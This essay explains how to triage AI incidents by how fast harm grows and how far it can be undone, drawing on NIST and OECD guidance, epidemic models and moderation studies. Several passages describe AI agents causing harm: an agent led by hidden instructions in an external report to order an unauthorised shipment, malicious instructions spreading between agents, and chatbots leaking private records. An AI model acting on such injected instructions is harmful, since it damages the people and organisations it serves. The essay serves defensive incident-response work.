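# Prioritizing AI incident response by speed of harm and reversibility

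## What triage decides and the terms it uses

AI incident response is the work people do when an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. They find out what is going wrong, stop it, look for the cause and repair what they can. Few organisations have the staff to do all of this for every incident at once, so someone has to decide which incidents to respond to first and how much capacity to give each one. This decision is called triage, a term from emergency medicine.

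Suppose a health insurer has one response team on duty and two open incidents. An AI agent that prepares the monthly bills has overcharged 40,000 customers by about $50 each, roughly $2 million in all. The insurer's support chatbot has also started quoting other people's claim files, including diagnoses, to whoever is chatting with it. It has disclosed twelve customers' records to strangers so far.

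The billing error is far larger, both in people affected and in money, and it is the one filling the phone lines. But the insurer has a record of every charge, so it can refund the money on Thursday almost as well as today, although a refund won't cover what a customer lost if a rent payment bounced in the meantime. Nobody can make a stranger forget a diagnosis, and the chatbot will disclose more of them while it stays up. A team that sorts by size alone will spend the afternoon on refunds while the leak continues. To rank the two incidents, the team also needs to know how much harm another hour will add to each, and how much of that harm anyone could later repair.

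### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it | A coding agent deletes a customer's database, or tries to and a permission check blocks it |
| Triage | Deciding which incidents get limited response capacity first, and how much | Two engineers go to the leaking chatbot and one to the bills |
| Severity | How bad the harm is, leaving aside when it comes and whether anyone can undo it | An agent that misdirects a firm's payroll does worse harm than one that double-books a meeting room |
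| Time-to-harm | The time from now until the next serious harm if nobody acts | A faulty purchasing agent will place its next bulk order at midnight, four hours away |
| Recoverable share | The fraction of a harm, from 0 to 1, that someone can later restore or make good | An agent deletes 100 equally valuable files and backups hold 90 of them: 0.9 |
| Preventable harm | The harm that acting now would still avert; harm already done is not part of it | A chatbot has leaked 12 records and would leak 40 more by evening: only the 40 count |
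| Cost of delay | The unrecoverable harm that each further hour before containment adds | The chatbot exposes five more people's diagnoses every hour |
| Point of no return | The moment after which no available action can prevent or undo the harm | A thief finishes posting a stolen model's weights on public file-sharing networks |

Containment means stopping an incident from causing or spreading further harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause. Taking the chatbot offline contains the leak even if no engineer can yet explain it.

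Security teams define an incident more narrowly. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the definition in a 2014 US law: an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or that violates laws or security policies. This fits the insurer's billing agent badly, because nobody broke in and the agent had permission to send bills. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, instead counts events in which an AI system's behaviour departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards by more than society or the organisation will tolerate. It also warns that many AI incidents first look like ordinary security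 incidents, and only later analysis points to the AI. Responders may therefore have to rank an incident before they know what kind it is. According to a post on Microsoft's security blog, when there are no categories for the new kinds of harm, staff file them under "other" and the information that would have helped to rank them is lost.

Severity also has a narrower meaning here than in much policy writing. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in 2026 to help companies deal with the harms their AI systems may cause. The guidance defines severity by scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediability (how far anyone can return those people to their earlier situation). The OECD then adds likelihood to decide what comes first, but does not include speed as a factor.

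Folding irremediability into severity works for a yearly risk review but less well during a live incident, because responders can often undo less of the harm the longer they wait. In one of the OECD's own examples, an AI system gives biased recommendations in a welfare service, and thousands of families lose their financial aid. An agency that catches the error within days can repay the money and leave little lasting damage. After three months, some of those families may have lost their homes, and repaying the aid will not get them back. A single severity score fixed on the first day would miss this change.

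Even so, Microsoft's responders say that severity is hard to quantify simply, and that the usual security metrics can't fully capture how much it matters who is harmed and how. For example, the same fault in the same model can produce inaccurate medical information and inaccurate trivia, which can differ in severity.

### Where triage falls in the response

Incident response has seven stages: prepare, detect, analyse, contain, remove the cause, recover and learn. The insurer prepares by deciding who may switch the chatbot off. It detects the leak when a customer complains or a monitor flags an odd answer, and analyses it by checking whether the quoted files are real and how many people have seen them. It contains the leak by cutting off the chatbot's access to the claim files. To remove the cause, it might repair a faulty permission setting. It then recovers by bringing the chatbot back under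 closer watch, and uses what it learned to change how it connects the next one.

NIST's 2012 guide grouped these stages into four phases and drew them as a loop, with lessons at the end. In the revision that replaced it (Special Publication 800-61, revision 3), Nelson and colleagues reorganised them under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Lessons feed back from every function as soon as someone learns them. Nelson and colleagues made the change because incidents, which in 2012 were relatively rare and usually over in a day or two, are now frequent and often take weeks or months to recover from. Longer incidents overlap more, so teams have to choose between them more often.

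Triage belongs to the Respond function, after someone has declared an incident and before the main containment work begins. Nelson and colleagues divide it into two reviews. Responders first check that the incident is real and estimate its severity and urgency. They then review it in more detail, sorting it by type and deciding how quickly to respond based on its scope, likely impact, time-criticality and the resources available. Nelson and colleagues reject first-come, first-served handling and call evaluating risk and setting priorities perhaps the most critical decision points in the process.

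The guide is much less definite about how to set those priorities. Its examples of factors include how critical the affected asset is, how the incident affects operations and data, how far an attack has progressed, who the attacker is, and recoverability. It does not weight these factors or explain what to do when two of them conflict, as they do for the insurer. Each organisation is expected to build its own method, which can be simple or very complex. That is reasonable for a guide meant for almost every kind of organisation, but it does not tell the insurer's team how to resolve the conflict.

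Triage also continues throughout an incident. Nelson and colleagues want teams to track every open incident so that they can reassign people when one turns out worse than it looked. First impressions are often wrong, and they list estimating an incident's magnitude among the hardest parts of the job. Early estimates go out of date faster with AI systems. Microsoft points out that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. Its responders therefore stop ongoing harm first and investigate in parallel, so the stages overlap in practice.

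### Who performs triage, and what each can see and switch off

The developer that built the model, the business that deploys it, and a public authority may all be ranking the same incident at the same time, each in its own queue.

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can observe use across all its customers. Nelson and colleagues note that service providers in general can compare events across customers, so they may spot an attack before any single customer does and may use what they learn from one to protect the rest. The developer can also filter certain requests, suspend an account, return to an earlier version of the model or withdraw the model from everyone. But it sees little of the consequences. It may see that the insurer's chatbot produced a paragraph about a diagnosis without knowing that the paragraph described a real person, or that a stranger read it. Privacy settings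 further limit what it can see, since AI systems often keep few logs and delete them early. A developer that has published its model's weights for anyone to download cannot shut down the copies.

The insurer, as the deploying business, has nearly the opposite problem. It knows its customers, holds the claim files and hears the complaints. Without asking anyone, it can take the chatbot down, cut its access to the files or revoke the billing agent's permission to charge cards. But it usually cannot examine the model or learn whether many other companies currently have the same fault.

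The AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical case in which nobody combines these partial views. A manufacturer uses an AI agent to plan production and shipping. The agent reads an external report containing hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection) and orders an unauthorised shipment at night. Staff notice only after the goods have left, when the point of no return has passed. The model's developer replies that the model is normal, the service provider says only that the command was unexpected, and the investigation stalls. The manufacturer is the only organisation able to stop the warehouse line, but it understands the least about why the line started.

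To describe such situations, the institute sorts AI systems by whether the operator can observe what the system is doing and whether the operator can control it. An operator that can only observe sees the harm continue but cannot stop it. If the operator can control the system but cannot tell which part is at fault, it tends to overreact by shutting down everything. If the insurer's only switch turns off every digital service it runs, containing the leak will also cause major disruption, and the team will hesitate to act on an incident that it has correctly ranked first.

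Public authorities see mostly what companies tell them or what they have the power to demand. In the European Union, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. They include requests for information, access to models and model recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. An authority can act against a company that refuses to act itself, and can notice when several developers report the same failure, but it is badly placed to stop a leak within hours of its start.

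Inside each organisation, the person who ranks incidents may lack the authority to act on the ranking. Incident handlers usually set the order, while leadership may keep the decision to shut down a critical service. Nelson and colleagues therefore recommend that the policy name the roles that may disconnect or shut down systems, and that contracts with outside providers state what the provider may do, such as whether it may deactivate a service immediately. Otherwise a night-shift handler at the insurer can put the leak first within five minutes and then spend two hours trying to reach an executive. Between organisations, the OECD says each company should do its part and none should shift its responsibility onto the others. Both suppliers in the institute's shipping case roughly followed this principle.

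### A proposed rule: the unrecoverable harm that waiting would add

The insurer's team could rank incidents by how much unrecoverable harm waiting would add. Under this rule, the leak comes first, because each hour exposes more people and no one can reverse the exposure, while waiting an hour to deal with the refunds does little harm that the insurer cannot repair later. Severity still counts, because it measures how much each unrecoverable loss matters. Evidence could show that the rule does not work well.

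Prioritizing harms by speed and reversibility has established precedents. In its 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the United Nations tells companies that cannot address every harm at once to begin with those that are "most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable". OpenAI uses related criteria for planning, well before any particular incident, to choose which dangerous model capabilities to prepare for. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

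The proposed rule ranks incidents by the unrecoverable harm that waiting adds, so a harm must be both fast and irreversible to rank high. By contrast, the United Nations prioritizes the most severe harms, even when a company could repair them later, and its commentary gives severity still more weight. OpenAI accepts either speed or irreversibility. Under the proposed rule, a harm that arrives within minutes but that a refund will fix ranks low, and so does an irreversible harm that is still a month away, at least for now.

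On a quick reading, NIST's 2012 guide, since superseded, supports the opposite order, with the refunds first and the leak second. It describes an incident with a high impact on operations and an easy recovery as an ideal candidate for immediate action, which sounds much like the billing error. Its example of a "Not Recoverable" incident is sensitive data that an attacker has taken and posted publicly. For incidents that can't be recovered from, it advises against spending scarce resources on a long response, except to prevent a recurrence.

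The advice is sound for a leak that has ended. Once the data is public and nothing more is escaping, hurrying prevents very little harm, and the team may as well turn to the refunds. But the insurer's chatbot is still leaking customer data. The team can't undo the exposure of the first twelve customers, but it can still protect the next forty. The rule therefore prioritizes harm that responders can still prevent over whatever looks most permanent. If someone has already shut down the chatbot, the leak becomes a lower priority, however bad it was.

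Some objections remain. Diagnoses and dollars have no common unit, so ranking them requires a value judgement that two sensible managers could make differently. A large recoverable harm can also wait behind a stream of small irreversible ones until it is no longer recoverable, and 40,000 overcharged customers may reasonably object to waiting. The most practical objection is that responders must estimate how much harm a delay would cause within minutes, while they are still working out what has happened. If their estimates are bad enough, sorting by severity alone would work as well and take less time.

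## Estimating how fast the harm will grow

To rank incidents by how much harm a delay would add, a team has to forecast the next few hours, and it can't always do that from the last hour alone. Some incidents do the same amount of harm every hour. In others the harm multiplies, and some do nothing until a known moment and then do all their harm at once. A team that confuses these patterns will misjudge the effect of a delay, even if it has measured the harm so far exactly.

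### Three shapes of harm over time

The insurer's leaking chatbot does harm at a steady rate. It exposes five more people an hour, so waiting four hours exposes twenty and waiting eight exposes forty.

The faulty purchasing agent will place its order once, at midnight. Waiting does no harm until the last moment when someone can still stop the order, but after that the whole order goes through. If revoking the agent's access takes half an hour, that moment is 11:30 p.m. The team can do other work first, as long as it is sure when the order will be placed and someone keeps track of the time.

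Harm multiplies when each piece of it produces more, as when an infected computer infects two others and those infect four. The usual measure of this growth is the doubling time: the time in which the harm done per hour doubles while an incident is uncontained. The formula for the rate is:

rate at time *t* = starting rate × 2^(*t* / doubling time)

Adding up the rate over the whole period gives the total:

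total harm by time *t* = (starting rate × doubling time ÷ 0.693) × (2^(*t* / doubling time) − 1)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Both formulas assume a constant doubling time, which is rarely true for long. Some harm fades by itself.

Suppose incident X does 10 units of unrecoverable harm an hour, a rate that doubles every six hours, while incident Y does a steady 100 units an hour.

| Hours without containment | X: harm per hour | X: total harm | Y: total harm |
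|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 20 | 87 | 600 |
| 12 | 40 | 260 | 1,200 |
| 24 | 160 | 1,298 | 2,400 |
| 31 | 359 | 3,023 | 3,100 |
| 36 | 640 | 5,453 | 3,600 |
| 48 | 2,560 | 22,073 | 4,800 |

X's rate passes Y's after about 20 hours, and its total passes Y's after about 31.

Suppose both incidents have just begun and the team can contain only one now. If the other must wait six hours, leaving X causes 87 units of harm and leaving Y causes 600, so Y should go first even though X is the one that is growing. X should go first only if the incident left behind would wait more than about 31 hours. A short doubling time alone is therefore not a reason to set other incidents aside. But a team that first hears of X twenty hours after it began should contain X first however long the wait, because by then X is causing harm as fast as Y and is still growing.

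This comparison assumes that X will be as easy to contain later as it is now. It will be harder if engineers have to clean each infected machine by hand, because after 24 hours X will be sixteen times its starting size. A job that takes ten minutes now could then take nearly three hours.

### What a delay costs in an epidemic

Epidemics are a well-studied case of harm that multiplies. In 2020, researchers at Columbia University modelled how COVID-19 spread within and between 3,142 US counties. They fitted the model to reported cases and deaths from 21 February to 3 May to estimate how transmission fell after control measures began in mid-March. They then reran the model with the same changes in transmission starting earlier. They estimated that starting one week earlier would have prevented 54% of US deaths by 3 May, or about 35,000 (95% interval roughly 28,500 to 41,700), and that starting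 two weeks earlier would have prevented 89%.

In the New York metropolitan area, acting a week earlier would have avoided 86% of the COVID-19 deaths. The growth formula gives about the same saving for an outbreak that doubles every two and a half days, because such an outbreak grows about sevenfold in a week. That doubling time is close to the 2.4 days implied by the early growth of nearly 34% a day cited in Scientific American's *Counterfactual Experiments Are Crucial but Easy to Misunderstand*. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* describes a German modelling study in which moving social distancing by five days changed the total number of cases at least threefold.

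All of these figures rest on assumptions, because nobody observed the world in which the US acted earlier. The Columbia researchers called their own scenarios idealised, since real governments face uncertainty, economic worries and a public that may be slow to comply. In *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, reviewers at Johns Hopkins University objected that the model lumps all control measures together and that the results apply mainly to densely populated cities.

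A similar claim about England caused a public dispute. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry said in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) that a mandatory lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation replied in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the inquiry had overstated the certainty of this figure. The regulator had also learned that the modellers moved the voluntary measures a week earlier too, so the figure was not the effect of the lockdown alone. The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the wording was too definite but stood by the conclusion that the lockdown came a week late.

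Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, had already gone further by rebuilding the English model. They corrected some of its disease durations and let transmission vary freely, where the original let it change only at twelve chosen dates. In their version, infections were probably falling some days before the lockdown began. If so, the lockdown didn't start the decline, though it may still have had an effect. They concluded that the model is not a sound basis for estimating how many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved.

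The Columbia model, which Wood and Wit did not examine, has a related weakness. It moves the whole fall in transmission a week earlier, including whatever part came from people staying at home voluntarily. It therefore estimates the benefit of an earlier fall in transmission, but gives little indication of which order or policy would have produced one. Studies of a single measure can find much smaller effects. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that timing had only a modest overall effect on when cases and deaths peaked, though the effect was stronger in the regions that acted late.

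Even if this criticism is right, a measure that stops a multiplying harm prevents far more of it when it takes effect early. But the epidemic studies are much weaker evidence that any particular measure will work, and acting early doesn't help if the team shuts down the wrong system.

### Spread that nobody has noticed yet

A team can also respond quickly to every case it sees and still fail to stop the harm from spreading. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when isolating sick people is enough to end an outbreak. They used two quantities. One is the reproduction number, R0, which is how many people each infected person infects when everyone is still susceptible. The other, θ (theta), is the share of transmission that happens before the infected person has symptoms, or without symptoms ever appearing.

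Isolation can prevent only the spread that comes after symptoms. Even if it is perfect and immediate, each person will already have infected R0 × θ others. The outbreak shrinks if that product is below 1, meaning θ is below 1/R0. Fraser and colleagues estimated R0 and θ for four diseases from published studies.

| Disease | R0 | Share of spread before or without symptoms (θ) | What they concluded |
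|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | Under 11% | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | Up to 20% | Isolation needs contact tracing as well |
| Pandemic influenza | Below 21 | 30% to 50% | Very hard to control even with both |
| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | Over 80% | Both together would have done little early on |

HIV spreads far less readily than smallpox, yet it was harder to stop because most of its spread happens before symptoms appear. The model is deliberately optimistic in assuming that people mix evenly and that patients are isolated as soon as they show symptoms. In practice, patients take days to reach a hospital, and Fraser and colleagues show that each delay raises θ, because the infections during those days also happen before isolation.

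In *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues (2020) estimated the effect of that delay by simulating outbreaks person by person, with 1,000 runs for each combination of conditions. In their main scenario, an outbreak starts with 20 cases, each person would infect 2.5 others on average, and health workers trace 80% of contacts. When isolation came an average of 3.8 days after symptoms began, 89% of the simulated outbreaks ended within three months. When the average delay was 9.1 days, as in the early phase in Wuhan, 31% did.

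The number of initial cases also mattered. With five, the chance of control was above 50% even with modest tracing, but with 40, tracing 80% of contacts was not enough to control 80% of outbreaks. Tracing work also grows with the number of cases. If 100 new cases appear in a week and each has 20 contacts, health workers have to trace 2,000 people. The simulation put no limit on how many contacts they could handle, so it probably understates how much delay hurts a team with fixed staff.

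Hellewell and colleagues also assumed that isolation always works, that every case with symptoms is eventually reported, and that only 15% of spread happens before symptoms. One later estimate of that share, cited in *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases*, was between a third and a half. These assumptions probably made the 89% too optimistic for the real virus. Observational evidence on contact tracing agrees with the models but is much weaker, and the systematic review *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* rates its certainty as very low.

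The threshold also applies outside biology. Suppose a company's AI agents pass a malicious instruction to one another, and each affected agent spreads it to four more. If more than a quarter of that spread happens before a monitor flags the agent responsible, engineers will not end the incident by switching off each agent once it is flagged, however quickly they act. They would also have to trace and pause the agents that received messages from the affected ones, or block messages between all agents until they know more.

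### Which AI harms multiply

To tell whether an AI harm multiplies, a responder can ask whether one case causes the next. With most ordinary faults, it doesn't. If a chatbot miscalculates a tax deduction for everyone who asks, those people don't pass the error on to other users, so the harm scales with the number of users.

That number can still be very large. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) mentions Muse, a system for AI agents that Meta released in September 2026 and that quickly reached more than four million users. A fault that hurt one in 10,000 users would hurt 400 people, and another million users would add 100 more. While a product is growing quickly, a harm of this kind can look as if it multiplies. Dividing the harm by the number of users shows whether it does. If the harm per user stays flat, the growth comes from adoption, and pausing new sign-ups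 would stop it.

Harm can grow as people and other AI systems copy an output. If a chatbot invents a dangerous home remedy and a reader posts it, others may repost it, and other AI systems may pick it up from the web and repeat it to their users. Correcting the chatbot removes one source, but the copies can keep spreading because they are outside the developer's systems.

Instructions that pass between agents can multiply much faster. Fraser and colleagues give a rough formula for the doubling time as 0.693 times the average interval between one infection and the next, divided by R0 − 1, where R0 is the average number of others that each infected agent infects. If each agent infects three others and the average interval is 20 minutes, the number of affected agents doubles about every seven minutes. If each infects fewer than one other on average, the chain dies out. Limiting how many agents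 each one may message can therefore matter more than the speed of the response team.

Self-spreading malware is the closest match to a disease. University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026 that publicly available AI models could power a worm, according to Matias and Zhang.

Even harms that do multiply differ from epidemics in several ways. Biology sets a minimum interval between one infection and the next, usually days, but software has no such minimum. The 7-1-7 target in public health allows seven days just to detect an outbreak, and an instruction that doubles the number of affected agents every seven minutes would finish spreading long before then. In a company with 2,000 agents, the instruction would spread from one agent to all of them after about eleven doublings, or 77 minutes, though in practice growth slows as unaffected agents become scarce. The growth formula therefore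 describes only the early part of such an incident, and using it to forecast the next day would predict far more affected agents than the company has.

If the fault in an AI incident lies in a model that a developer runs on its own servers, one change can stop it for every user at once, which no health ministry can do with an epidemic. But a bad update to such a model also reaches every user at once, leaving no early phase in which to catch it. A human attacker, unlike a virus, may also notice the response and change plans, for instance by restarting the attack from many places.

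### Estimating a doubling time from early counts

Responders can estimate a doubling time from as few as two counts:

doubling time = elapsed time × 0.693 ÷ ln(later count ÷ earlier count)

Suppose a team finds 10 newly compromised accounts in the first hour, then 14, 20 and 28 in the next three hours. The hourly count grew by a factor of 2.8 in the three hours between the first count and the last. The doubling time is therefore 3 × ln 2 / ln 2.8, or about two hours.

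Counts this small are sensitive to chance. Counts of independent events typically vary by about their square root, so the 10 could easily have been 7 or 13, and the 28 could have been 23 or 33. Combining the extremes gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 3.6 hours, and the team should use that range instead of the single figure. Plotting all four counts on a logarithmic scale also helps, because harm that multiplies at a constant rate falls roughly on a rising straight line.

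The counts must cover only the new harm in each hour, because a running total rises even when the harm is steady. If ten more accounts are affected every hour, the total goes from 10 to 20 in the second hour. A hurried reader may see a doubling and expect 40 and then 80, but the next totals will be 30 and 40.

Reporting lag distorts the estimate in two ways. If every report arrives four hours late, the doubling time is right but the counts are four hours out of date. If harm doubles every two hours, it is already occurring at four times the reported rate. More often, some reports arrive quickly and others slowly, which makes the most recent counts too low. For example, if the true hourly counts are 10, 20, 40 and 80, and the team has so far received 100%, 90%, 60% and 30% of the reports for those hours, it sees 10, 18, 24 and 24. It may conclude that the incident is levelling off when harm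 is still doubling every hour. To avoid this, the team should date each case by when the harm happened, and either leave out the most recent hours or divide their counts by the share of reports that has normally arrived by then.

The Columbia researchers allowed for an average of nine days between a person becoming contagious and the case being confirmed. At the early growth rate of nearly 34% a day, infections could grow more than tenfold in that time. Because of this lag, when the researchers simulated lifting the controls, confirmed cases kept falling for almost two weeks before a large new wave appeared. Similarly, if a team reopens a system and sees few complaints on the first day, that is only weak evidence that the harm won't return.

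Better detection usually makes growth look faster than it is. If an incident harms a steady 100 users an hour, and a new monitoring rule raises the share the team catches from 10% to 30%, the hourly count rises from 10 to 30 with no change in the harm. This can also happen across a whole industry. Matias and Zhang write that after an OpenAI security test compromised another AI company's systems in the summer of 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. These new cases emerged partly because people had started looking, so they would be a poor basis for estimating a doubling time.

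More effort at detection doesn't always raise the share detected, though. US testing capacity grew substantially in March 2020, but the Columbia team estimated that infections grew faster and that the share caught by tests fell from 18% to under 10% in about two weeks. Reported cases therefore grew more slowly than the epidemic. Wood and Wit left the health system's test results out of their analysis of England because testing capacity and the criteria for getting a test kept changing.

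AI responders can often correct for this better than epidemiologists can. They can run the new monitoring rule over logs from earlier hours, so that earlier and later counts are measured the same way. They can also check a fixed number of randomly chosen conversations every hour and track the share that shows the fault, which doesn't depend on who complains. Neither method works if the operator has deleted the logs or never kept them.

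The estimate only has to be accurate enough to settle which incident the team contains first. In the example of X and Y, the time until X's total passes Y's is proportional to X's doubling time. If the team knows only that X doubles every four to twelve hours, X's total will pass Y's after 21 to 63 hours. If the team can get to the second incident within ten hours, Y goes first throughout that range, and refining the estimate further would waste time. If X might be doubling every hour, its total could pass Y's after only about five hours. The order is then in doubt, and a few minutes spent on better counts could change it.

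## Working out how much harm a late response can still prevent

Unlike an outbreak, some harm happens mostly near the start and then fades without anyone stopping it. Suppose someone uses an AI image generator to fake a photo of a local baker being arrested and posts it on a social network. Thousands of people may see it that afternoon, but by the next day hardly anyone new sees it. A responder who hears about the photo on the second day can still delete it, but whether to do that before other work depends on how many views the deletion would prevent.

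### The half-life formula

If the number of new views per hour halves every *h* hours, then *h* is the half-life of the exposure. Removing the post *d* hours after it went up prevents this share of all the views it would ever have had:

share prevented = 2^(−*d* / *h*)

At any moment, half of the views still to come will arrive within the next half-life. With a half-life of two hours, removal after two hours prevents 50% of the views, removal after six hours prevents 12.5%, and removal after 24 hours prevents about 0.02%. If the baker's photo would have had 20,000 views in all, removing it at those times would prevent 10,000 views, 2,500 views and about five views.

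Responding faster prevents a lot of harm early on but almost none later. If a team cuts its delay from three hours to one, it prevents about 7,000 more views of the photo, whereas cutting the delay from 26 hours to 24 prevents two.

The delay in the formula has to be for one particular post. A team that removes half its posts after one hour and the other half after 47 hours prevents about 35% of the views, nearly all of them on the posts it removed quickly. Putting the team's average delay of 24 hours into the formula would wrongly suggest that it prevents almost none.

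### Real posts fade more slowly at the end

Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, tracked about 5,000 tweets, checking their view counts a thousand times over eleven hours and again after a day. The median tweet collected half of its first-day views within 79.5 minutes, but the fastest tenth took about seven minutes or less and the slowest tenth took more than five and a half hours.

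The rate of new views also fell quickly at first and slowly later, roughly in proportion to one over the time since posting. On that curve, a tweet with a 79.5-minute half-life still has about 24% of its first-day views to come after six hours. The formula gives 4% because it assumes that views halve at a steady pace.

Engagement with Facebook posts also has a long tail. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025), posts from news and entertainment pages took a median of three hours to reach half of their engagement (likes, shares and comments), but only 83.5% of engagement came within 48 hours. With a three-hour half-life, the formula would leave less than 0.01% of engagement still to come after 48 hours, but the actual figure was 16.5%. Part of the gap arises because three hours is the median, and a minority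 of posts keep attracting people for days.

This tail gives late removal some value, but not much. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) examined over two million Facebook posts by US news sources from around the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. In normal times, the removed posts disappeared after a median of 21 hours, and their removal prevented 21% of their predicted engagement. Six days after the riot, Facebook began removing older posts, and those 1,416 removals prevented less than 1%. The researchers could not tell whether Facebook or the publisher had deleted a given post. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample in English, Ukrainian and Russian and found that removals prevented 24–30%.

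The formula is therefore good enough for a first estimate, but it will often underestimate how much harm late removal can still prevent. A platform that keeps view logs can get a better estimate by checking how many more views similar posts received after the same number of hours.

### What models of moderation add

The formula treats each post as independent, but a harmful post can draw others. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled this with a self-exciting point process, in which each post temporarily raises the chance of more. They fitted it to about 479,000 tweets with #climatescam and 279,000 with #americafirst or #americansfirst, all from the second half of 2022.

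In a typical #climatescam discussion, each post directly led to an average of 0.75 others, half of them within seven and a half minutes. A chain that starts with one post therefore grows to an average of four in all (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² and so on). In the fitted curve, about 14% of direct responses are still to come after 24 hours. Removing each harmful post 24 hours after it appears lowers the 0.75 to about 0.65, which shortens the average chain from 4 posts to 2.8, a 29% reduction. For #americafirst, where each post led to only 0.44 others, the reduction was 13%. Both reductions are far larger than the half-life formula would give, partly because responses tail off slowly and partly because each post prevented would have led to more.

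These results are probably optimistic. Nobody judged which tweets were harmful, so the model assumes harmful and harmless ones spread the same way. It also assumes moderators find every harmful post in the chain and remove it on time.

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, modelled whole topics instead of single posts. They used 10.5 million tweets from 454 bursts of misinformation during the 2020 US election. In their model, each post makes its topic more visible by an amount that depends on how many followers the poster has, and that visibility decays as people lose interest. They fitted the model to each burst in five-minute steps, then simulated the bursts again with different measures.

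Stopping all posts on a topic after 30 minutes cut the total by 94%, and stopping them after four hours still cut it by 56%. A topic outlasts its individual tweets because new posts keep it going. Lowering a topic's visibility by only 10%, starting at four hours, cut posts by 45%. Platforms could do this by no longer recommending the topic, and they might act sooner because a mistake would do less damage than if they had blocked the topic entirely.

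Those figures assume that the platform catches every burst, and the benefit shrinks sharply if it catches one in five. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore tested a more realistic package:

- reduced visibility for 5% of bursts after two hours, with outright removal of a fifth of those after four hours
- prompts that make users 10% less likely to share misinformation
- bans on accounts that Twitter had already removed, and on large or verified accounts after three incidents

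Together, these measures cut posts by 53% in the model, and a stricter version cut them by 63%. The model covers one platform and leaves out bursts of posts that it fitted badly, such as those driven by heavy news coverage. Twitter never tried the combination, and fewer posts don't necessarily mean that fewer people were misled.

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used platforms' own records of removals in 2024, from a public EU database, to estimate how long illegal posts stayed up. The estimated averages were 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. They then simulated how posts spread among 10,006 accounts connected as on Twitter. When removal took less than nine hours on average, it prevented about 95% or more of the harm by every measure. When it took an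 average of one day, it cut both views and the number of people reached by about 60%. When the average exceeded 46 days, removal made no noticeable difference to how much illegal content was circulating.

The 60% is higher than the 21% that Goldstein and colleagues estimated for a similar delay. In the simulation, removal times vary at random around the average, so many posts disappear within hours, and deleting a post removes it from every feed it has reached. The simulation also assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones, and it leaves out posts recommended from accounts a user doesn't follow. For a single post on a fast feed, the 21% from Facebook is the safer guide because it is based on actual removals.

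### How copies restart the clock

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Rosen, a Facebook vice president, wrote in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that fewer than 200 people watched during the broadcast and none of them reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the video began, 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. By the time Facebook removed the original, it had about 4,000 views.

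But before anyone alerted Facebook, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after they had gone up, so roughly 80% of the copies it found never appeared on the site. Rosen gave no view count for the other 300,000, but if only one in 75 had been viewed once, they would have matched the original's whole audience. Alabama Public Radio's *Facebook Admits Mosque Shooting Video Was Viewed At Least 4,000 Times* (2019) described the further views as countless.

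Each new upload begins its own period of high exposure. Suppose that every copy of a video would get 1,000 views with a two-hour half-life, that someone uploads a new copy every six hours, and that moderators remove each one after six hours. Each copy then gets 875 views, and the video gets 3,500 a day for as long as the uploads continue. The harm stays steady, although a responder who considered only the first upload would expect it to have ended on the first day. If each copy led to more than one new copy, the daily views would grow.

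Blocking 80% of the copies at upload would cut the 3,500 daily views to 700. Halving the removal time to three hours would cut them only to about 2,600, so the engineers' time is better spent on recognising copies. Copies can be difficult to recognise when people alter the file. Facebook found over 800 visibly different versions of the Christchurch video, some edited to evade detection and others filmed from a television or computer screen. It began matching the soundtrack to catch versions whose picture had changed too much to match.

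A responder should therefore check for new copies before concluding that an incident has faded. Another reason for caution is that if moderators act late, many users who have seen toxic posts can start spreading them at once, as *Evaluating Moderation in Online Social Network* (2025) found in a simulation.

### Removal deadlines and half-lives

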